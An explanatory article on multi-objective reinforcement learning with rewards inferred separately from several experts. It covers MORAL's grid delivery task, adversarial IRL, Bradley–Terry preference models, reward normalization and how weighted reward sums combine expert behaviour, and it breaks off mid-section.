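# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with reward functions learned from several experts

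## What is learned, from whom, and why keep the rewards separate?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Normally an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward. Writing a good rule is hard even for a single goal, and harder when the people with a stake in the agent's behaviour disagree about what it should do. For such cases, multi-objective reinforcement learning with learned rewards infers a reward from each person's or group's behaviour, keeps these rewards separate, and treats the trade-off between them as a distinct problem.

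Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) tried this on a small delivery task, using a method called Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (MORAL). An agent moves around a grid that contains delivery points, people who need help, dirty tiles and vases. Its main job is to deliver packages, but it also has demonstrations from two experts. In this field, an "expert" is any person or program whose demonstrations or judgements the learner treats as evidence of what is wanted, and here both were programs. One expert helps people, the other cleans tiles, and both steer around the vases. A run lasts only 50 steps, so the agent cannot do everything.

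### The task in formal terms

The state is the layout of the grid at a given moment: where the agent, the people, the tiles and the vases are. The actions are a move in one of four directions, an interaction with a neighbouring cell, or nothing. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A reward function attaches a number to a state and an action, for instance +1 for a delivery. The return of a trajectory τ is the total reward along it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

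R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Peschl and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a package that arrives on the last of the 50 steps counts for about 95 per cent as much as one that arrives on the first.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward function. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process, which differs only in that its reward is a vector of several numbers. In the delivery task, the vector has three components: a hand-written primary reward for deliveries, a reward inferred from the helper and a reward inferred from the cleaner. The components of such vectors are more often criteria like time or cost, but *From Preference-Based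 to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) also lists an interpretation in which each component is the payoff of a different agent. A vector with one learned reward per expert is close to that.

A policy's expected return is now a vector too, and two vectors cannot always be ranked. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every component and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front. The table shows five hypothetical policies for a simplified version of the task, with one point for each person helped, one point for each tile cleaned, and no discounting.

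| Policy | People helped | Tiles cleaned | Total at weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Total at weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Total at weights 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Policy B dominates E. The other four policies form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires judging how much helping matters compared with cleaning. Scalarization weights express that judgement as numbers. Each component is multiplied by its weight, the results are added up, and the policy with the highest total is chosen. A has the highest total at the first set of weights, B at the second and C at the third.

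No weighting makes policy D the best, because it beats C only if helping has a weight above 0.4 and beats B only if that weight is below 0.25. A, B and C therefore form the convex coverage set, the part of the Pareto front that some weighted sum can select. D may be a sensible compromise, but a method that relies on weighted sums will not choose it.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The learner never sees an expert's reward function. It has to work from behaviour or from judgements.

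A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produced. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be a good choice. If an expert walks past three dirty tiles to reach a person, a reward that values helping above cleaning explains this behaviour better than one that values cleaning above helping. MORAL learns a separate reward function for each expert, using a variant called adversarial IRL. Weng points out that IRL assumes the expert follows an optimal policy, but people often don't.

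Comparisons ask for less. A query shows someone two trajectories, and the person says which is better. To learn from the answer, the learner needs a model of how preferences produce answers, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(τ) for the vector of rewards added up along trajectory τ, and w for the weights. Then

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(w · r(τ₁)) / (exp(w · r(τ₁)) + exp(w · r(τ₂)))

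Suppose run 1 helps four people and cleans one tile, while run 2 helps two people and cleans four tiles. For someone with weights of 0.8 on helping and 0.2 on cleaning, run 1 is worth 3.4 and run 2 is worth 2.4. With this difference of 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that they pick run 1. For someone with equal weights, the runs are worth 2.5 and 3.0, and the chance drops to 38 per cent. So if someone whose weights are unknown picks run 1, the odds that they have the helping-heavy weights rather than the equal ones roughly double.

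The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding a constant to both changes nothing. Multiplying every reward by ten, however, raises the 73 per cent to 99.995 per cent. The size of the rewards therefore also encodes an assumption about how consistent the person is.

In MORAL, Peschl and colleagues take demonstrations from several experts but require a single expert to answer the queries, and that person's answers determine which Pareto-optimal policy the agent learns. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses comparisons to learn the reward functions. Each expert answers a separate set of queries, and the learner fits one reward function per expert, choosing the function that makes that expert's answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. The method needs no demonstrations, and it does not use anyone's answers to set the weights between experts.

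The formula also assumes that a person can always rank two trajectories, if only noisily. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, dispute this. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to choose between a fast, risky drive and a slow, safe one. Researchers commonly discard such pairs, but Drago and colleagues think the learner can use them to find where the objectives conflict. They therefore allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or the two are incomparable. However, they prove that with two or more objectives, any model that gives sensible answers in the extreme cases has a non-convex fitting loss, so a fitting procedure can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best available.

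### What one pooled reward hides

The obvious alternative is to pool everyone's answers and fit a single reward. Developers of language models have largely done this, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

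Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer the other content. The Bradley–Terry model then fits a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, against the grant. It would fit the same gap however much the other 20 per cent stood to lose, or if the users did not disagree at all and each picked the other content four times out of five. Averaging what users actually gain could favour the grant instead. If the information is worth 10 units to each low-income student and leaves everyone else 1 unit worse off, the mean gain from showing it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

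Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting learns a reward that ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule favours broadly acceptable options over those that some people love and others hate. This is a defensible way to settle a disagreement, but nobody chose it, and the learned reward function doesn't record that people disagreed. People who understand the procedure can also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

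Adikari and colleagues tested separate rewards in four simulated control tasks, with two scripted experts who wanted conflicting things. In two of the tasks, one expert preferred fast running and the other a slow, energy-saving gait. An agent trained on a single reward fitted to both experts' answers made no real progress by either expert's standard. Neither did an agent that learned the two rewards separately and then maximised their plain average. The second result suggests that learning separate rewards does little good if they are then combined in a fixed average. The evaluation somewhat favours LEMUR, because it trains six policies and is scored for each expert on the best of them, while the two pooling agents have one policy each. That probably doesn't explain the pooling agents' flat learning curves, but it would widen any gap.

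Adikari and colleagues also keep rewards separate because different people know about different things, a reason that doesn't depend on conflict. An ordinary operator can tell whether a robot picked up the object, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the grip will hold or the joints will wear out. In a pooled reward, the specialist's few answers may be outweighed by everyone else's.

### When the trade-off changes

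A single reward also ties the agent to one trade-off. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a self-driving car approaching a speed bump. Braking yields rewards of (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) for speed, cost saving and comfort, and accelerating yields (5, −0.2, −1). A passenger with a bad back and no hurry has weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which give braking a total of 1 and accelerating a total of 0. A late passenger might have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which give totals of 0.51 and 2.16, so the car should accelerate. A designer who had kept only the first passenger's totals could not have calculated the new ones.

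Keeping the rewards in a vector lets the learner apply new weights without consulting the experts again, but it still needs a policy suited to those weights. MORAL trains one policy at a time, and Peschl and colleagues reran its second stage for each set of preferences they tried.

Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which nobody can supply the weights in advance. A transport authority may have to balance delays against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. Or a committee may have to decide, and its members, who have different preferences and agendas, would find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to agree on numbers for hypothetical ones. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue that an engineer who tunes a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable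 is guessing at the preferences of the people responsible, such as a government, and making their decision for them. Such tuning can also miss better policies. They cite work on a vehicle clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly, in which a first study got acceptable results from one combined reward and a second found better policies by trying several ways of combining the objectives.

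They also expect separate rewards to make behaviour easier to explain. Suppose a robot is asked why it broke a vase. With one reward, it can only report that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. This advantage shrinks when the rewards are learned from experts. In the delivery task, each expert's reward combines a main activity with a dislike of broken vases, so a component shows which expert would object but not what they would object to.

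Not everyone thinks a vector is necessary. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to a paper by Sutton and three co-authors, reports their answer to the multi-objective case, which is that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. This is mathematically correct, and once the weights are known and a weighted sum is really what people want, the vector adds nothing to the choice of policy. The disagreement is about what to do before then. When several experts disagree, the weights are unknown, so the argument for a vector looks strongest here.

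*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) applies that argument to alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend and value. The ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks that researchers have proposed for constraining such systems all require decisions that weigh potentially conflicting factors. Vamplew and colleagues show that these frameworks can be written as utility functions, but conclude that the usual practice of maximising a single expected utility supports such decisions poorly. (Vamplew and Dazeley also co-wrote both the Roijers and Hayes surveys, so the three works are not independent.) They address the form of the reward but leave open how to obtain its values. A designer who writes a reward vector by hand must get several reward functions right instead of one, which is the reason Peschl and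 colleagues give for learning the components.

Learning the reward functions does not settle which ones belong in the vector. Peschl and colleagues concede that technical approaches cannot by themselves decide which values an agent should have. They cite Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which treats this as the normative part of the alignment question, namely what values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. In the delivery task, somebody chose a helper and a cleaner to supply the demonstrations and decided whose comparisons would set the balance between them, and the algorithm takes both decisions as given.

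### Three tasks

The algorithm still has to infer a reward function for each expert, learn how to trade the rewards off, and find a policy that does well under that trade-off. Methods order these tasks differently, and not all of them attempt all three. MORAL infers the rewards once, at the start. It then repeatedly trains the policy for a while on its current estimate of the trade-off weights, gets one comparison, and updates the weights. LEMUR keeps revising the rewards as the policies improve, and it doesn't learn a trade-off. It produces a set of policies, and each user picks one.

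Errors carry over from one task to another. If the cleaner in the demonstrations worked mostly in one corner of the grid, the inferred reward may partly reward standing in that corner, and no choice of weights will separate this from the reward for cleaning. The policy also affects the trade-off, because MORAL draws its queries from trajectories that the agent produces during training. If the agent never tries a certain balance of the objectives, no one is asked whether they would prefer it.

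## How is a reward function recovered from each expert's demonstrations?

Demonstrations never determine a unique reward function. Gleave and Habryka (2018) point out in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. An IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the reward functions that explain the demonstrations.

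### Maximum-entropy IRL

MORAL takes its rule from maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It models the expert as noisily rational, so that a trajectory is exponentially more likely the higher its return. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. A run with a return of 5 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a return of 4, and 20 times as likely as one with a return of 2. A reward of zero now implies that the expert acts at random, so it loses to any reward that makes the demonstrations more probable.

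For any two trajectories, the formula gives the same odds as the Bradley–Terry model. As in that model, the size of the rewards reflects how consistently the expert acts on a preference, which is not the same as how much the expert cares about it.

The learner adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. If the reward is a weighted count of events, each adjustment compares the average count of each event in the demonstrations with the average expected from an agent following the current reward. If the cleaner averages eight tiles per run and the agent would average five, the learner raises the weight on tiles. It stops when the averages match. The agent's averages are hard to calculate because even the delivery task, with nine actions and 50 steps, has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible action sequences.

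### Adversarial IRL, step by step

Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2016, which is described in the 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They recast the problem as a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Fu, Luo and Levine found that learning worked very poorly when the discriminator judged whole trajectories, as Finn's did. Their 2017 paper, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL), which judges one step at a time.

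AIRL trains a policy π alongside a network that assigns a number f(s, a) to each action in each state. Together they make up the discriminator,

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

which estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The learner adjusts f to bring D closer to 1 on the expert's steps and closer to 0 on the policy's. The loss is the average of −log D over the expert's steps plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the policy's.
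3. Each of the policy's steps earns a reward of log D − log(1 − D).
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward.

The reason for the discriminator's odd form becomes clear from the reward in step 3. Since 1 − D = π / (exp(f) + π), the denominators cancel:

log D − log(1 − D) = log(exp(f) / π) = f − log π

Suppose the policy chooses an action with probability 0.25 and f is −0.5. Then D is 0.71 and the reward is −0.5 + 1.39 = 0.89. The −log π term gives a larger reward to actions that the policy rarely takes, which stops it from settling too early on a few actions. A policy that maximises the total of f − log π over a run produces trajectories with probability proportional to exp(total f), as the maximum-entropy model requires. Runs of the policy can therefore serve as a sample of the possible trajectories, which are too numerous to list.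 Fu and colleagues show that once the policy maximises this total for the current f, training the discriminator amounts to fitting the reward by maximum likelihood.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert's and the discriminator does no better than chance, so D is 1/2 everywhere. Then exp(f) = π, and f is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. Fu and colleagues identify this with the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than what the expert usually achieves from that state. So f scores how well each step fits the expert's way of acting, rather than directly rewarding what the expert values, such as by giving a point per clean tile.

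### One run for each expert

MORAL runs AIRL once for each expert, using demonstrations labelled with that expert's name (unlabelled ones need other methods). It keeps f and the policy trained to imitate the expert. In the delivery task, each run takes 6 million simulated steps.

Learning each reward in a separate run makes no use of what the experts have in common. The helper and the cleaner both avoid vases, but each run has to learn this from scratch. Gleave and Habryka tested whether sharing information between experts reduces the number of demonstrations needed, using a small grid world with three related reward functions. They gave the learner 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and only a few for the third, and penalised reward estimates that were far from the average of the three. Two demonstrations of the third were then enough for a near-optimal policy in all five repetitions,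 while a learner that treated the third reward on its own needed at least 50. However, they used an older form of maximum-entropy IRL that works only in small, fully known environments, and their attempt to apply the idea to AIRL failed.

Different behaviour doesn't always mean different rewards. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody et al., 2026) studied 3,186 voyages by 202 ships in the Canadian Arctic. Predictions for new ships were 16.5 per cent worse when the reward varied by ship than when all ships shared one reward. Most of the apparent differences between ships came from their routes and the ice they met. The experts in MORAL's experiments were designed to differ, but with human experts it would be worth checking whether their rewards differ before learning a separate one for each.

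### What the demonstrations leave open

Several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations well. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is called reward shaping. For example, Φ could rise as the agent gets closer to a dirty tile. The agent would then gain reward for approaching the tile and lose it for moving away, so over a run the added rewards would mostly cancel, leaving only the values of Φ at the start and the end. Someone watching an optimal cleaner in one environment therefore cannot tell whether it likes being near dirt.

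Fu and colleagues deal with this by splitting f into two learned parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms can absorb the shaping. g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a fairly mild condition on how states connect holds. Peschl and colleagues build their reward networks in the same way but keep all of f, including the shaping.

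Shaping in the learned rewards should do little harm in training, because the environment stays the same and a weighted sum of shaped rewards is just a shaped version of the weighted sum. But it can distort comparisons between runs. If f is the advantage, a run's total roughly measures how well the agent did relative to what the expert could have achieved from the same starting layout. A run that helps seven people when the expert would have helped nine can therefore score below a run that helps five when five was the most possible. A person who counts the people helped would prefer the run with seven, and the learner would misinterpret that answer.

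### Why scale matters

The scale of a learned reward hardly affects which policy is best when the reward is used alone, but it matters when the learner adds several rewards together. *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), the master's thesis from which MORAL developed, shows how unstable this scale can be. In a small simulated warehouse fire, an agent learned to rescue nearly all six lost workers whether it had 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 demonstrations. But with fewer demonstrations, the learned rewards were larger in absolute terms and varied more between repetitions on identical data.

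Overfitting explains this. With 10 or 50 demonstrations, the discriminator can memorise them and immediately distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's. If its output D is 0.01 on a policy step, the reward for that step is −4.6. If D is 0.01 on all 75 steps of the warehouse task, the total is about −345. If D is 0.5, the reward is zero.

Peschl also combined the rescue reward with a hand-written reward for standing at a fire extinguisher. With a weight of about 0.2 on the extinguisher reward, the agent saved everyone and spent the remaining time at the extinguisher. At 0.15 it spent much less time there, and at 0.25 it no longer saved everyone. Doubling the learned reward would have the same effect as cutting the weight from 0.2 to 0.11, so a weight tuned on one AIRL run may not work on the next if the scale of the learned reward changes.

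MORAL learns its weights from answers to queries, which reduces the effect of differences in reward scale but does not eliminate it. Suppose typical runs have a return of 200 on the helper's reward and 2 on the cleaner's. If run A is 10 per cent better than this on the helper's reward and run B is 10 per cent better on the cleaner's, the improvements are 20 and 0.2. The weight on the helper's reward would have to be about 0.01 for these improvements to count equally.

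Suppose that the two weights add up to 1, that every split is equally likely at first, and that the person picks run B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with equal weights would do this about once in 20,000 times. The learner uses the answer to update its probability distribution over weights, and the result is called the posterior. The probability that the weight on helping is below 0.2 rises from 20 per cent before the answer to 97 per cent in the posterior. If the person pressed the wrong button, the error has nearly ruled out most of the possible weights.

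### Dividing by the imitation policy's return

Peschl and colleagues divide each reward by the absolute value of the return that the expert's own imitation policy earns on it:

normalized fᵢ = fᵢ / |J(πᵢ)|

Here J(πᵢ) is the average return of the policy that imitates expert i. AIRL has already produced that policy, so calculating J(πᵢ) takes almost no extra computation. In the example, both typical returns become 1 and both differences become 0.1. The same answer now raises the probability of a weight below 0.2 from 20 per cent to only about 21 per cent.

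Low sensitivity to each answer limits the harm from a mistaken one, but the learner also gains little from a careful one. Peschl and colleagues mention that multiplying all the rewards by a further constant adjusts this sensitivity, though they did not need to do so in their experiments.

The choice of divisor is a convention. One could equally divide by the gap between the imitation policy's return and a random policy's, or by the spread of returns across runs, but this would change the relative sizes of the rewards. The same problem arises when someone moves a learned reward to a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward to be transferred has no definite value until one fixes a normalization.

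MORAL's normalization also has an odd consequence. If AIRL succeeds completely, f is the log-probability of the expert's actions, so the size of the imitation policy's return measures how unpredictable the expert is. Suppose one expert takes the same action 99 per cent of the time in each state, while another splits that 99 per cent evenly between two equally good actions. In both cases the remaining actions share the last 1 per cent equally. Over 50 steps, ignoring discounting, the divisors are 3.8 for the first expert and 38 for the second. A rare action scores almost the same with both experts before normalization, −6.7 and −6.6, but −1.7 and −0.17 afterwards. The more predictable expert's objections therefore count ten times as much, regardless of how strongly either expert feels.

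If an expert's behaviour never varies, the divisor is zero and the method fails. Real AIRL runs don't quite reach the ideal solution, and overfitting can make the divisor much larger, but nothing in the procedure prevents it from being at or near zero. Peschl found that the normalization worked well enough in practice, but the tests used simulated experts whose behaviour was deliberately somewhat random, which would tend to keep the divisor from getting too small.

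Normalization also sets the relative scale of the experts' rewards. Matching the helper's performance counts as much as matching the cleaner's, even if the helper is preventing injuries and the cleaner is removing dust. The demonstrations provide no evidence for or against this choice. In MORAL, the person who answers the queries can override it, and with enough answers it should matter little. If there are few answers, or someone sets the weights by hand, the arbitrary scale still affects the result.

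### Do the rewards work without the policy that produced them?

After AIRL learns the rewards, MORAL freezes them and trains a new agent on weighted sums of them. This works only if a frozen reward can be used to train an agent other than the one it was learned with. Peschl and colleagues found that retraining on AIRL rewards lowered performance, and concluded that the rewards are entangled with the states the imitation policy visited.

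Gleave and Habryka had run into the same problem. In their experiments, training a new policy on the learned reward failed from most random starting points, even when the policy trained alongside the reward did well. AIRL itself also did worse when the best behaviour varied. They tested it on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side, one worth 100 points and the other -100. AIRL found near-optimal solutions when the good flag was always on the same side, but 100 demonstrations were not enough for reliable success when the flags switched sides between episodes. AIRL can handle some variation, though, since it worked in the warehouse, where workers were placed randomly.

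A likely reason for the retraining failures is that the discriminator is trained only on steps from the expert and the current policy. Late in training, both stay close to good behaviour, so f gets little correction in other states, but a new agent visits those states when it starts learning. In MORAL, an agent that balances helping against cleaning may also spend time in situations that neither expert's AIRL run covered well.

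Much of the research on reward transfer concerns a harder case, in which the environment changes. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward g learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. Rewards that also depended on the action produced no forward movement. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary discriminator rewards fail in such tests because they depend on how often each state and action occurs, and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment. MORAL retrains in the original environment, so it avoids this problem unless the agent is moved to a different one.

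For retraining in an unchanged environment, the evidence is mixed. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) reports that policies trained from scratch on rewards from a modified discriminator reached expert performance on all but one of the simulated robots tested. In the more recent Arctic study, which used real behaviour, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it, and counted how often the agent reached destinations from voyages held out of training. The success rate was 9 per cent for a random policy, 59 per cent with a simplified form of AIRL, and 81 per cent with the state-only part of standard AIRL. This suggests that MORAL may lose some performance on retraining by keeping the whole of f.

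In the same study, how well a learned reward performed depended on the measure, and a reward that fits the demonstrations well may still be a poor one for training new agents. Routes planned directly from the simplified AIRL reward were 12 to 14 times too long. A simple linear reward gave the most realistic routes, but new agents trained on it learned to loiter in high-reward areas, and their success rate fell from a peak of 38.5 per cent to 17.5 per cent. An older implementation predicted the ships' next moves better than any other learned reward, but the new agents it produced reached their destinations only 35 per cent of the time, and results varied hugely between repetitions.

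*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argues that the limits on transfer come from the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, not from the AIRL framework. The unstable Arctic results fit this argument but don't establish it. If the argument is right, more stable training would help MORAL without changing its design.

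More varied demonstrations could also help, since earlier work showed that a reward transfers if the expert demonstrates it under sufficiently different dynamics, such as on both dry and slippery floors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Its method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the environments that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Peschl calls the reliance on AIRL arguably the main drawback of MORAL, but expects that better IRL methods could easily replace AIRL, since the later stages need only a reward function for each expert and a way to put those functions on a common scale.

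## How are the experts' rewards combined into one policy?

MORAL trains a new agent on a weighted sum of the learned rewards. Nobody knows the right weights at the start, so the algorithm estimates them while the agent trains.

### The training loop

The learner begins with a prior, which is its probability distribution over weights before anyone has answered a query. The prior in Peschl's thesis treats all sets of weights as equally likely, provided that no weight is negative and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. With two rewards, each weight then averages 0.42. Training repeats four steps:

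1. The learner averages the weights over its current distribution and uses these averages to turn the reward vector into a single reward.
2. The agent trains on this reward for a fixed number of steps.
3. During this training, the learner samples pairs of the agent's trajectories and keeps the pair whose comparison promises to reveal most about the weights.
4. A person says which trajectory in that pair is better, and the learner updates its distribution to the posterior.

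The agent keeps its policy from one round to the next, so each answer redirects training that is already under way. This takes much less computation than training a separate policy for every plausible set of weights and letting someone choose among them at the end.

Averaging the weights discards the learner's uncertainty. Suppose the posterior gives a 50 per cent chance to weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a 50 per cent chance to weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent trains as if the person valued both rewards equally, even though the posterior gives that no probability. The person's further answers should show which weights are right, but until then the agent may be training for a compromise the person does not want.

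For step 2, MORAL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent collects a batch of trajectories with its current policy and estimates, for each action it took, how much better or worse the outcome was than usual from that state. PPO then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. These estimates are noisy, and one large change based on a bad batch can undo much of what the agent has learned. PPO therefore uses a training objective that stops improving once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20 per cent and a successful action had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 does not improve the objective any further in that update.

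Peschl also adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy is. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a given state, and about 2.2 if it is equally likely to choose any of the delivery task's nine actions. Without the bonus, the agent could settle on behaviour that suits the current average weights before the person has answered enough queries to correct them.

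### What the weighted sum optimizes

The entropy bonus also makes it possible to say what kind of compromise the agent is looking for. Maximum-entropy IRL associates each learned reward fᵢ with a probability distribution pᵢ over trajectories, in which a trajectory is exponentially more likely the higher its return. If AIRL has worked, this distribution describes how expert i behaves. Theorem 3.1 of Peschl and colleagues concerns an agent that maximizes

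E[Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(τ) − Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where fᵢ(τ) is the total of expert i's reward along trajectory τ, the weights are fixed, none is negative, and they add up to 1. The second term is the entropy bonus. According to the theorem, the best policy for this objective is also the one that minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p_π ‖ pᵢ)

where p_π is the distribution of trajectories that the policy produces. The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if p often produces things that q makes very unlikely. So the agent looks for behaviour that every expert might plausibly have produced, with more attention to the experts who have larger weights.

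The proof takes only a few lines. The probability of a trajectory under the policy is the product of the action probabilities and the probabilities of whatever the environment does in response. The environment's part is the same in pᵢ, so it cancels in the ratio. Writing Zᵢ for the constant that makes pᵢ add up to 1, this leaves

KL(p_π ‖ pᵢ) = E[Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − fᵢ(τ)] + log Zᵢ

Now multiply by wᵢ and add over the experts. Because the weights add up to 1, the log π term appears exactly once:

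Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p_π ‖ pᵢ) = E[Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(τ)] + Σᵢ wᵢ log Zᵢ

The last sum doesn't depend on the policy, and the rest is the agent's objective with the sign reversed, so minimizing the whole expression maximizes that objective.

Peschl's thesis combines this with a known result about which distribution has the smallest weighted sum of divergences. It is a normalized product:

p*(τ) ∝ p₁(τ)^w₁ × p₂(τ)^w₂ × …

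In a deterministic environment, the agent can reach this distribution exactly from any given starting layout. If the environment is partly random, the agent may only be able to get close, because it controls only its own actions.

### One decision with two experts

As a simple example of the formula, suppose a run consists of a single choice. The agent can help someone, clean a tile, or take a compromise option that does some of each. Expert 1 mostly helps, expert 2 mostly cleans, and each takes the compromise 30 per cent of the time.

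| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Coin toss between experts | Equally weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Clean | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Compromise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, the product formula takes the square root of the two experts' probabilities multiplied together. This gives √(0.69 × 0.01) = 0.083 for helping, the same for cleaning, and √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30 for the compromise. Dividing these three values by their total, 0.466, gives the last column. The weighted sum of KL divergences is 0.76 for this policy, 1.01 for the coin toss and 1.44 for a policy that copies one of the experts.

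Adding rewards therefore multiplies probabilities, and one very small factor keeps the product small. Expert 1 almost never cleans, so expert 2's strong preference for cleaning has little effect. The combined policy favours the compromise because neither expert rules it out, even though it is neither expert's favourite. An agent that learned to imitate the pooled demonstrations would aim for the coin toss instead, and 70 per cent of the time it would do something that one of the experts strongly avoids. Policy orchestration, which alternates between separately trained policies, is also closer to the coin toss.

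*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) describes adding rewards as a way to make a robot do X and Y, such as move to a target and avoid an obstacle. The paper contrasts this with taking a soft maximum of the rewards, which makes the robot do X or Y. In the example above, the soft maximum of the two experts' rewards gives exactly the coin toss.

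### When the shared option is a bad one

Both of MORAL's simulated experts avoid breaking vases, and ideally the combined agent does too. Peschl's thesis uses the product formula to show that if every expert gives a set of bad trajectories a low enough probability, the combined policy will also make them unlikely, whatever the weights.

How low a probability must be to veto an action depends on how much else the experts have in common. Suppose expert 1 helps with a probability of about 0.99, cleans with a probability of 0.00001 and breaks a vase with a probability of 0.01. Expert 2 has the same probabilities with helping and cleaning swapped. The geometric means of their probabilities are 0.003 for helping, 0.003 for cleaning and 0.01 for breaking the vase. Because each expert nearly vetoes the other's preferred action, the combined agent breaks the vase 61 per cent of the time after normalization,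 although each expert does so only once in a hundred decisions.

This example is extreme, and an agent in a 16 × 16 grid will usually have better options that both experts find acceptable. But no single threshold for the experts' probabilities can guarantee safety for every pair of experts. Peschl calls the theorem an approximate justification, not a formal criterion that will hold in every environment.

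### Why MORAL trains a new policy

AIRL has already produced an imitation policy for each expert, but combining these policies by multiplying their action probabilities in each state can fail over many steps. This method would avoid training another policy, and it would be exactly right for a single decision.

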